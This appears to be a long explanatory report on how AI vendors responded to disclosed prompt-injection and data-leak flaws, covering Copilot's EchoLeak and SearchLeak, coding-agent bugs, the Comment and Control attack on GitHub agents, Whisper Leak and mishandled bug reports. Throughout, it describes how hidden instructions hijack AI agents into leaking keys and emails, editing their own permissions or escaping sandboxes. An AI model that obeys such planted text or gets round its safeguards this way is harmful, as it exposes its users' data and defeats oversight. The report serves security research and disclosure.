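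People had long questioned whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft says it does when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend, and EchoLeak clearly met that test.

The CVE put a prompt injection flaw in the same databases as flaws in other software. The security team at a bank or hospital that uses Copilot could find the entry, compare its score and ask Microsoft about it. Rehberger's 2024 attack also stole email from Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Rehberger's account mentions no CVE. Microsoft announced the new policy in June 2024, around the time that attack stopped working.

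The CVE came too late to help anyone reduce the risk. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented EchoLeak, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions that customers could configure Copilot to ignore outside email. If that worked, knowing about the flaw would have let some customers protect themselves between January and May.

### Microsoft's account of its defences

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) set out its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are probabilistic, so Microsoft accepts that some injections will get through and tries to prevent them from doing harm by limiting which files Copilot may use, blocking known routes for stolen data and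 asking the user to approve certain actions. In separate guidance for developers, Microsoft recommends assuming that injection is inevitable, much as David C does.

Microsoft gives the picture leak as its example of a blocked route and credits Rehberger by name for reporting it. It also says it dealt with "the general class of issues, including variants", for instance by blocking certain untrusted links. Microsoft's account is much clearer evidence of outside influence than OpenAI's January 2026 post on the same leak.

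The claim about variants was already doubtful in July 2025, because EchoLeak was a variant of the picture leak and Microsoft's account doesn't mention it. A deterministic defence also guarantees only the rule it enforces. The trusted list was meant to stop data from reaching strangers, but it only ensured that the browser loaded pictures from approved servers. Data could still reach strangers if one of those servers forwarded requests.

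### Four more findings in a year

Varonis, a data security firm, reported the next attack, Reprompt, on 31 August 2025. It began with a link to Microsoft's own Copilot Personal site. The link contained a prompt that Copilot carried out as soon as the page opened. Copilot removed private data from a web address before fetching it, but according to Varonis' *Reprompt*, this safeguard covered only the first request, so later ones could carry the data out. The attacker's server could keep sending new instructions even after the victim closed the tab.

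Red Hot Cyber dates the fix to 13 January 2026, 135 days after the report. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* found no CVE and no reports of abuse. Varonis said at the time that Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

Rehberger had meanwhile noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display small web pages inside a chat. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how this new preview feature became another way to leak data. Microsoft had evidently anticipated the danger, because the software removed pictures from these pages. But a web page can also load fonts, and a request for a font can carry stolen text just as a request for a picture can. The list of trusted sources for fonts was less strict than the one for pictures. The lists also differed between the Microsoft sites that hosted Copilot, and some included test servers and what seemed to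 be employees' user names.

Rehberger reported the preview leak on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it 140 days later, on 5 March 2026. A hostile document could also plant an instruction in the long-term memory that Copilot had gained, making Copilot leak passwords from later conversations too. Microsoft fixed the memory flaw sooner, in December.

In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), the attack again began with a ready-written request in a link. The Next Web notes that filters for suspicious links were unlikely to catch it, because the link led to a real Microsoft site. Copilot's software made pictures in the answer harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the picture. The list of trusted sites did not stop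 the attack either, because it allowed Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it received.

Varonis found another one-click leak, in Copilot Personal, and published it in August as *CoSnitch*. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* dates the report to December 2025 and the fix to 18 August 2026, at least 230 days later. The fix may have come earlier, because Microsoft's notice of 18 August describes the flaw as already fixed.

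| Finding | Finder | Reported | Fixed | CVE | Did customers have to act? | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in links | Rehberger | 17 January and 10 February 2024 | by 2 July 2024 | none mentioned | not mentioned | none mentioned |
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs | January 2025 | May 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | no | none |
| Reprompt | Varonis | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | none | Red Hot Cyber advised installing Windows updates | none |
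| Preview leak | Rehberger | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | CVE-2026-24299 | not mentioned | none mentioned |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | date not given | by 4 June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 | no | none |
| CoSnitch | Varonis and others | December 2025 | by 18 August 2026 | CVE-2026-24301 | no | none |

The statements about abuse come mostly from Microsoft, which is in the best position to check but also has an interest in the answer. Some attacks may leave little evidence to check. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in customers' audit logs.

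### What carried over from ordinary software

Microsoft's disclosure routine carried over fairly well to Copilot. The company reproduced the flaws, fixed them before the researchers published, and paid Rehberger a bounty for the preview leak. After EchoLeak, it usually issued a CVE. Reprompt did not receive one, although CoSnitch, a flaw in the same consumer product, did.

The notices contain little detail. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes SearchLeak in one sentence as a failure to neutralise "special elements used in a command". That wording suits older flaws such as SQL injection better than a hostile request in plain English. Microsoft had used the same title in January for a different flaw, which scored 9.3, and used it again in March for Rehberger's preview leak.

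The severity scores are also hard to compare. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it only 6.5 out of 10, because the attacker could read data but not alter it or disrupt the service. CoSnitch scored 8.8, although Microsoft's title for it also mentions only information disclosure.

Microsoft took about twice as long to fix these leaks in Copilot as it had taken to fix Bing Chat. It needed 135 days for Reprompt, 140 for the preview leak and up to 143 for Rehberger's full report of 2024. All three exceeded the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day deadline, although Microsoft runs these services itself.

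### Failure to learn, or more to find

Microsoft may have learned from earlier flaws even though people kept finding new ones. Copilot gained the preview and the memory in 2025, and each gave attackers something new to use. More people were also looking for flaws, and one of the three finders Microsoft credits for CoSnitch was its own employee. Searching had become easier too, as Rehberger showed by getting Copilot itself to suggest ways around the preview's restrictions. The 2024 policy also made flaws visible that Microsoft might once have fixed without a public record.

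The clearest case of a later attack reusing a weakness Microsoft already knew about involves the trusted list. EchoLeak showed that a Microsoft service on the list could forward data to an attacker, and Aim Labs had described two such services. Bing was on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so a review of the other entries for the same behaviour should have found Bing's image search, which SearchLeak used a year later. Microsoft had apparently blocked the reported path without fixing the general weakness.

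The ready-written requests are weaker evidence. Microsoft had known about them since at least August 2025, and Taler was surprised that they still worked in the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards. But Varonis doesn't say when it reported SearchLeak, so it is unclear how long Microsoft had to apply what it had learned to that product. The preview leak is between the two in strength as evidence. Microsoft had learned that pictures can leak data and removed them from a new feature, but it did not take the same precaution with fonts.

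So new features and more searching probably explain much of the number, but not why the trusted list failed repeatedly. Some of Microsoft's deterministic defences held. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it, and none of these attacks bypassed that requirement.

As a broader repair, Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal files when Copilot composes an answer, though Copilot would then miss some relevant information. They say Microsoft reportedly added an option to exclude outside messages in some situations. Another possible repair is the exact-address rule that OpenAI adopted. Rehberger believed in spring 2026 that Copilot still lacked this rule. It would probably have stopped both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because their picture addresses began with a trusted Microsoft domain but also contained the victim's data.

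## The same kind of flaw reported to many companies

In April 2023 Rehberger reported almost the same picture leak to Microsoft and OpenAI, and only Microsoft fixed it promptly. Two companies are too few to show which response was unusual, but three later projects covered more of the industry. In August 2025 Rehberger published flaws in 15 AI products. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, used the same kind of attack on coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. Two Microsoft researchers reported a privacy leak to 28 language model providers, by their count. Each project kept the researcher or the flaw roughly the same across companies, which makes it easier to attribute different outcomes to the companies.

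### Twenty-nine posts in a month

Rehberger called the August series the Month of AI Bugs. Most of it was about coding agents, which read a project's files, write code and run commands. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of them about particular products. The other two cover research agents in general and a demonstration of an AI virus.

The attacks typically began with indirect prompt injection, for example through a comment in a source file. The damage depended on what the agent could do without asking its user.

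Willison summarised the first 15 posts and found the same few weaknesses in products from different companies. Amp and GitHub Copilot could edit their own settings, so an injection could make them give themselves permission to run further commands. OpenAI's coding agent Codex suggested a list of safe sites that included a cloud service where anyone can rent a server. OpenAI had made the same mistake with ChatGPT's url_safe. Devin, an agent that works largely unattended, had no protection against injected commands, and OpenHands had the same problems.

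| Product | Posts | Weakness | Reported | Fixed | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | pictures from a trusted domain | October 2024 | around August 2025 | |
| ChatGPT Codex | 1 | rentable servers on the suggested list of safe sites | | | |
| Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server | 1 | faulty check on which folders it may open | | | |
| Cursor | 1 | pictures inside diagrams | 30 June 2025 | 29 July 2025 | CVE-2025-54132 |
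| Amp | 3 | editing its own settings; invisible text; pictures | | by August 2025 | |
| Devin | 3 | no protection against injected commands | | | |
| OpenHands | 2 | leaked access tokens; running an attacker's program | | | |
| Claude Code | 1 | address lookups without approval | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | CVE-2025-55284 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 | editing its own settings | | | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Google Jules | 3 | pictures; unrestricted internet access; invisible text | | | |
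| Amazon Q Developer | 3 | address lookups; running code; invisible text | | | |
| Windsurf | 4 | leaked secrets; lasting changes to memory; invisible text; missing controls on outside tools | | | |
| Manus | 1 | exposing a private server to the internet | | | |
| AWS Kiro | 1 | running an attacker's code | | | |
| Cline | 1 | data leak | | | |

Blank cells mark open questions, not unfixed flaws.

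Anthropic's fix was one of the fastest. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, but Anthropic had exempted a few that looked harmless. Four of these look up internet addresses, and a lookup sends the requested name to a server that an attacker may control. A hijacked Claude Code could therefore leak a stolen key by putting it in the name. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger found the four by asking Claude to go through the list of exempt commands. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity and reported a fix after 11 days.

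Cursor, a code editor, had the same picture leak in its diagrams. It can draw them from a text notation called Mermaid, and a diagram could include a picture from any server. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* says that the company resolved the problem within a week and shipped the fix in its next major version, 29 days after the report.

Both companies finished well within the usual 90 days, whereas OpenAI took about ten months to address the url_safe gaps. But Cursor's quick fix may have been incomplete. In October 2025 Cursor received a second CVE for the same diagram feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 1.6 as affected, although the July fix came out in version 1.3. Either the first fix missed a route or a later version reopened it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), an entry in another public database, doesn't name the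 discoverer of the second leak.

The two companies also told the public at different times. Cursor's CVE appeared on 1 August, three days before Rehberger's post. Anthropic had fixed its flaw in June, but MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) shows that nobody reserved a CVE number until 12 August, the day after Rehberger published. The record went public on 16 August, 71 days after the fix. Rehberger's private report was enough to get the flaw fixed, but his publication probably prompted the public record.

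Severity scores are a poor way to check whether two flaws are comparable. In both of these attacks, text in a file made the agent steal a developer's keys. Claude Code's flaw scored 7.1 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no special access. Cursor's scored 4.4, and MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) assumes that the attack is complex and the attacker already has high privileges. Those assumptions are hard to reconcile with Rehberger's demonstration, in which the attacker only had to get the victim's editor to read a file. The two scores also use different versions of the scoring system.

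### Whether usefulness explains the unfixed flaws

Willison thought the remaining flaws stayed open because most repairs would have made the tools much less useful, and considered some of the products "simply insecure as designed".

The cases with known dates fit this explanation. Claude Code loses little if it asks permission before looking up an address, and few people need external images in their Cursor diagrams. But Devin is meant to run commands and browse the web while its user does something else, so having to ask before every step would remove much of the reason to use it.

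Willison's explanation fits invisible text less well. Rehberger found that Amp, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer all followed instructions written in characters that people can't see. Removing such characters should barely affect users, and Amp's makers fixed the flaw. If Google and Amazon left it open, they must have had some other reason. The titles of Rehberger's posts call Jules and Amazon Q Developer vulnerable, but this is weak evidence that the flaw was still there, because his titles for Claude Code and Cursor don't mention a fix either, and both companies had made one.

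The series can't be used to estimate the industry's failure rate, because one person chose the products and had a reason to choose some of the worst. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the campaign was partly meant to draw attention to unresponsive vendors and "encourage accountability and timely action". Most products appear only once, so a single quick or slow repair determines how the company looks. The flaws also varied in severity. An attacker who could run any command in Devin had far more power than one who could read a Cursor user's stored memories.

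Rehberger was also well known to these companies by 2025. They may have answered an unknown researcher more slowly.

### One attack on three coding tools

Guan's attack took place entirely on GitHub. Many software projects use a GitHub service called Actions, which runs automated jobs when somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Some of these jobs start an AI agent to read what the person wrote, so the agent may be reading a stranger's text on a machine that also holds the project's secret keys.

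Guan put instructions in that text. The hijacked agents collected the keys and posted them back to GitHub, where Guan could read them. Guan called the method Comment and Control. He first found the flaw in Anthropic's tool, reported it in October 2025, and then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the others. He published the results on 15 April 2026.

The companies' responses below come from ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. ThreatCluster reproduces Guan's account.

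| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| First response | asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data | accepted the report; exact reply not published | closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce |
| Change | blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | added warnings to the model's instructions | none announced, but said it was exploring further restrictions |
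| Payment | $100, November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, March 2026 |
| CVE or advisory by April 2026 | none | none | none |

The Next Web described Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan and SecurityWeek both give the figure.

GitHub first told Guan that the issue did "not present a significant security risk". Guan then took apart Copilot's published code and found a filter that GitHub had written to keep these same keys away from the agent's commands, which showed that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid only after this work, though it still called the problem a known architectural limitation. A researcher with less time or skill would probably have had to accept the first answer.

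Anthropic took the report more seriously from the start. It confirmed that the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. But it also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is an odd thing to say about a product that checks other people's code for security problems, since some of those people will be hostile.

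None of the three removed the cause. Google added more warnings, which a model may not follow, but left its agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used to read the keys, but Guan points out that other commands reveal the same information. He told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle, although he had not tried a full bypass of the fix. He recommended giving each agent only the tools and keys its job requires. A reviewer that only reads code, for example, would not be able to run commands.

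### Why the missing notices mattered

A project usually adds a tool like these by naming it in a settings file, often with a version number. The project then runs that version until somebody edits the file. Many teams do this deliberately so that a compromised update doesn't reach them automatically. But they don't receive fixes automatically either, so they need someone to tell them when a fix exists.

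A CVE or an advisory normally warns users that a version is vulnerable. According to The Next Web, without either, scanners will not flag the old version and the people running it may never learn that they are exposed. The paragraph Anthropic added to the documentation would help only those who happened to check the documentation again.

Rehberger's flaw was in the main Claude Code program, which updates itself, so most users already had the fix when the CVE came out. Guan's flaw was in a separate tool whose users could stay on an old version indefinitely. Anthropic issued a notice for Rehberger's flaw but not for Guan's, although Guan's had the higher score and the tool's users needed a notice more.

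Guan's account doesn't include any company's explanation for not publishing an advisory. Anthropic did not object to CVEs in general, since in the same month that it paid Guan, it published one for a Claude Code flaw found by Adam Chester of the security firm SpecterOps. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) reproduces the notice, which thanks Chester and advises people who update by hand to install the latest version. A 2026 notice, also in GitLab's database, covers a flaw that attackers could reach through prompt injection. Anthropic seems to publish a CVE when a safeguard breaks, but not when a tool never had the safeguard. GitHub's phrase "architectural limitation" suggests a similar distinction, which may make sense to an engineer but doesn't help someone whose key was stolen.

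Guan's second dispute with Anthropic over notices concerned Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to let the program contact only approved sites. He found that a disguised server name could get past it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate and assigned no CVE. Anthropic replied that its own team had found the flaw first. It had put the fix in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and released it on 31 March, three days before Guan's report arrived.

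If those dates are right, Guan did not cause the repair, but his complaint about the notice is still valid. The flaw had been there since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, and the release notes didn't mention it. An earlier sandbox flaw, found by someone else, caused a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic to allow all of it. That flaw did get a CVE, but Anthropic attached it to an underlying software library that few Claude Code users would recognise, and Guan says users received no warning.

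Three tools are a small sample, and they were not equally exposed. By default, GitHub doesn't give secret keys to jobs started by pull requests from outside copies of a project, so the attack on Anthropic's tool worked only on projects with looser settings. Copilot would act only after someone on the project assigned it the malicious issue, though that person couldn't see the instructions hidden in it. GitHub had also given Copilot three defences that the other two tools lacked, and Guan had to get past all of them. These differences could justify different severity ratings or payments, but they don't explain why all three companies published nothing.

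### The pattern in 2026

Later findings suggest that the individual fixes had little effect on the general problem. In 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team found that another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose a project's secrets when it read untrusted material. In August the firm Novee Security presented flaws in Claude Code at the Black Hat conference, including one that allowed a pull request or an issue alone to reveal secret keys. 송 (2026) reported in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, on the South Korean site WikiTree, that Anthropic said the product was working as designed. Anthropic had told Guan something similar.

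Other researchers have begun to test one flaw across many coding agents. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Wiz found in six products. The flaw let a symlink, a file that points to another file, bypass the user's approval. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw shared by Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four let users pin a plugin to a fixed version, but the plugin's owner could still replace it with malicious code.

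The most useful of these comparisons, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), appeared in September. It covers eight flaws in seven coding agents, and four of the flaws had no patch when the details came out. They arose from the way the agents handled a project's configuration files, where engineers can find and correct the faulty behaviour, and not from prompt injection. The difficulty of fixing prompt injection therefore can't be the only reason that companies leave reported flaws open. Eight is a small number, though, and patches for some of the four may have been on their way.

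### Whisper Leak

The widest comparison concerns Whisper Leak, which is a side channel. In a side channel, private information escapes through an incidental property of a system, in this case the size and timing of encrypted messages. Unlike in a prompt injection, the attacker never sends the model anything.

Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can see the size and timing of each message. Answers on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns, which a program can learn to recognise.

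In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to a model 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations.

An eavesdropper looking for a rare subject needs a classifier that raises very few false alarms. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target subject. If the classifier catches a share r of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the ordinary ones, its precision (the proportion of its alarms that are correct) is r / (r + 10,000f). With r at 20%, a single false alarm among 11,716 ordinary conversations would reduce precision to about 19%.

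For 17 of the 28 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that the classifier could identify as many as a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision. The classifier made no false alarms at that level in the test, but the test was much too small to show that it would make none among millions of real conversations. The projections are also unstable. For GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft, precision falls from 100% to 2.3% when the share caught rises from 5% to 10%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The leak is real, but the headline figures overstate how certain its practical danger is.

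### Who fixed Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, giving various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated attempts to reach them. The paper doesn't name the companies in either group.

It is unclear how many companies received the report. The paper refers to 28 providers, but its results cover 28 models from only 11 providers. The authors may have also notified companies whose models they had not tested, or they may have counted models as providers. The four named repairs amount to one in seven if 28 companies received the report, and to more than a third if 11 did. There may have been more repairs, since the acknowledgements also thank Meta and unnamed "additional vendors" for helping to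 address the findings.

Both authors work at Microsoft, one of the companies tested, so they were independent of OpenAI, Mistral and xAI but not of Microsoft. Microsoft's Security Response Center helped them contact the other companies. *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft's public announcement of 7 November 2025, says the company worked with multiple vendors to reduce the risk. Several providers ignored the report, even though an individual researcher would have had a harder time getting replies. Microsoft was the last of the four named companies to finish, although it had to protect many models hosted on its cloud service Azure.

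The fix was simple and already known. In 2024 another team had shown that message sizes could reveal the content of a chatbot's answers, and the internet company Cloudflare had responded by adding text of random length to each piece of an answer. According to Security Affairs' *AI chat privacy at risk*, OpenAI and later Azure added a similar field of random text, and Mistral did much the same. The extra text barely affects users, because their software ignores it.

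Padding only partly fixes the flaw. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, it reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% would mean perfect separation of the two kinds of conversation. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, but they were Microsoft employees assessing their own company's fix.

Whisper Leak therefore also tests Willison's explanation. Companies could reduce this flaw without making their products noticeably less useful, and some still declined. They may have had a good reason, because the leak was worse on some companies' models than on others. The best classifier scored between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models and between 71% and 78% on Amazon's Nova models, compared with nearly 100% on Mistral's. Google's models send many words at a time, which gives an eavesdropper fewer sizes to compare. The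 researchers suspect that providers group words for speed or convenience and not for security, but even accidental protection gives a company less reason to do more.

That excuse doesn't apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Groq or Lambda. The classifier scored above 97% on every model tested from these companies, and none of them is among the four that the paper credits with a fix. They may have refused, failed to reply or made a repair that the paper doesn't mention. Rehberger and Guan named each company, so customers could ask it what it had done. McDonald and Bar Or named only the companies that acted, so the others faced no public pressure and their users couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the leak.

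## Reports that companies closed, disputed or missed

Several providers never answered McDonald and Bar Or's reports about Whisper Leak, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone read them. A group of cases from November 2025 to May 2026 is better documented. Most come from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of other companies' AI products and publishes dated accounts of its reports. A valid report can fail in at least five ways. The people who sort reports may reject or lose it, the company may consider the behaviour intended, the company may say it already knows, nobody may be able to reproduce the attack, or the report may never reach the company.

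### Lost in triage

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can review their applications' conversations in OpenAI's log viewer. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how this viewer displayed Markdown images, which allowed the same kind of data leak that ChatGPT once had. The firm built a mock application for bank identity checks that read a customer's details alongside text from the web. Hostile text from the web made the model write an image link containing the customer's data. The application detected this and blocked the answer. But developers are quite likely to look up a blocked answer, and when a developer opened the log, the viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker.

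PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties and triages reports for other companies. By 26 November, PromptArmor had supplied step-by-step instructions and answered three sets of questions. Bugcrowd closed the report as not applicable on 4 December, and PromptArmor then published an article about the flaw. OpenAI, which had not seen the report until the article appeared, reopened it on 22 January 2026, confirmed the flaw and said it was working on a fix.

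OpenAI's engineers would probably have recognised the problem at once, because they had been defending ChatGPT against the same leak for two years. OpenAI published its rule for safe addresses six days after reopening the report. The triagers had a harder job because, as PromptArmor concedes, prompt injection reports are difficult to fit into existing vulnerability categories. In this case the customer's application had worked properly and the model had misbehaved in a familiar way, so a triager could easily miss that the fault was in the page where the developer later read about it.

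Notion, which makes software for shared documents, had a similar failure over Christmas. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack that hides hostile text in a job applicant's CV. When a user asks Notion's assistant to update a hiring tracker, the assistant adds a picture whose address contains the tracker's contents, including salary expectations and notes on candidates. Notion saved the edit before the user approved it, and the browser had already fetched the picture, so rejecting the edit did not prevent the leak.

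PromptArmor reported a vulnerability in Notion through the bug bounty platform HackerOne on 24 December 2025. HackerOne asked for a different format, which PromptArmor provided the same day, and closed the report as not applicable on 29 December. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted the firm that day, explained that HackerOne had triaged the report before Notion's own team saw it, and had a fix running that night.

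Notion doesn't seem to have had a policy of dismissing such reports, and it had good reason to want them, having just dealt with an earlier leak in public. After that leak, Notion said it had improved its detection of injected text, including text hidden in attachments, and that a security team regularly attacked its products to find weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). That work might not have caught the December flaw, because the main fault was that Notion saved the edit too early.

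OpenAI missed PromptArmor's May 2026 report on ChatGPT for Google Sheets. Hostile text in an imported spreadsheet could make ChatGPT run an attacker's script with the permissions the user had given the extension, even if the user had turned off automatic edits. PromptArmor followed up several times and received only an automated reply. After publication, a member of OpenAI's security team wrote that the report had been overlooked because of a gap in the company's disclosure process. To stop the attack, OpenAI removed ChatGPT's ability to write Apps Script, the code that automates Google's spreadsheets, and said it would re-examine similar features in other products. Some readers thought the demonstration was unfair because its user had asked ChatGPT to follow a workflow written in the sheet.

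The triage contractors also handled some OpenAI reports well. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Patches 'ShadowLeak' Flaw That Let ChatGPT's Deep Research Exfiltrate Gmail Data*, Radware reported ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, before Radware published. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a leak of email from OpenAI's agent Codex that the firm reported through HackerOne on 21 April 2026. HackerOne took 15 days to ask for more details and another eight to validate the flaw, but OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published on 21 May. In the same spring, one of PromptArmor's reports to OpenAI led to a fix and another was mislaid, a difference that OpenAI's general attitude to prompt injection can't explain.

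### Superhuman's quick repair

Superhuman, an email company that Grammarly had recently acquired, received a similar report on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Its assistant could display pictures only from trusted domains, but these included the Google Docs domain, which Google Forms also uses. Google Forms accepts answers contained in a web address, so a hostile email could make the assistant submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form by loading such an address as a picture. In one test, a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

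Superhuman acknowledged the report that night. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the team escalated it on Monday morning and disabled the vulnerable features the same day. Superhuman made the first repair on Tuesday and repaired other products by 18 December. PromptArmor sent further findings on 5 January, Superhuman fixed those by 11 January, and PromptArmor published the article the next day, as the two had agreed. PromptArmor ranked the response in the "top percentile" of those it had seen to AI flaws. Willison (2026), in a post of the same name, also credited the company with treating the leak as a high priority.

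The flaw was no easier to understand than the ones HackerOne and Bugcrowd had rejected, but at Superhuman someone with the authority to switch off a feature saw the report within one working day. Switching the feature off protected users while the engineers looked for a proper fix.

### Google's known issues

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, on 18 November 2025. Within a day, researchers began reporting flaws, many of them old. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Antigravity was based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025 and published them that August. He found them again in Antigravity, including the picture leak.

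After the first reports arrived, Google published a page listing two known issues in Antigravity. Injected text could make the agent leak data or run commands. Willison (2025) noted that researchers could not claim a bounty for known issues, but that Google said it was working on fixes. Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard.

A list like this warns users and saves researchers from writing up something the company has already heard. Google also told The Mainstream (2025) that it encouraged outsiders to report vulnerabilities. But both entries were so broad that they could cover flaws with quite different causes and fixes.

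*Forced Descent* (2025), by the security firm Mindgard, describes how a project opened in Google's Antigravity could include a rules file that made the agent overwrite one of Antigravity's own settings files. Antigravity would then run the attacker's command every time it started, even if the user had uninstalled and reinstalled it. Mindgard reported this on 19 November, the day after Antigravity launched. Two days later, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and told Mindgard that "we already know about this issue".

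If the behaviour is intended, the finder has little reason to stay quiet because no repair is coming, but waiting makes sense if Google knows about a flaw and is fixing it. Mindgard could not tell which applied, and it disputed both. It argued that the flaw was not prompt injection, because Antigravity is supposed to obey rules files. That is not very convincing, since a stranger who supplies the project also supplies the rules. Mindgard had a much better argument in Google's own page, which asked people to file a report if they could make the agent run commands with automatic execution switched off. Mindgard's attack worked with it off.

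Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, without telling Mindgard, it widened the wording on data theft to include other routes, such as tools. Mindgard published that day. Google then replied that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether to fix it. Google's first impression was that the flaw was not severe enough for a reward, though a panel would look again.

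Others received similar answers. One finder, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), was told that an Antigravity attack was expected behaviour or a known issue, and out of scope either way. Another, known as P1njc70r, reported the picture leak and was told that it was intended.

Google's list of known issues also discouraged at least one report. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how a web page could make Antigravity steal a developer's passwords and send them out through its browser agent. PromptArmor didn't tell Google first, because Google had said it knew about the risk of data theft. But the list, as Mindgard quotes it, did not cover the browser agent. The attack also relied on a mistake in Antigravity's default list of permitted sites, which included one where anybody can create an address and read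 the requests sent to it. Google could have removed that site in minutes, but knowing in general that injection can leak data would not have led anyone to it. PromptArmor mentioned three more leaks without describing them. If it never reported those, Google may have had to find them itself.

Google later repaired parts of Antigravity. Magid and Kupchik (2026) reported in *The Space Race* that Google had fixed three issues they had disclosed but left two others because it did not think they crossed a security boundary. By April, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, the strictest setting ran commands in a sandbox and restricted network access. Researchers had also found a way out of the sandbox, which Google patched before they published.

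### When a company already knows

Other companies have also responded to reports by saying they already knew about the problem. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes how the firm Zenity showed that a customer's support request could reach a developer's Cursor agent through connected services and make it leak an access key. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to services with trustworthy content, leaving users to deal with the problem. That advice is hard to follow when users connect a service in order to read what customers write.

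Ayush Paul found that Claude could follow links on a page it had just opened, so a hostile site could make it spell out a user's name one link at a time. In 2026, Anthropic paid him no bounty because, it said, it had found the problem internally. Paul had no way to check that claim, but Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links.

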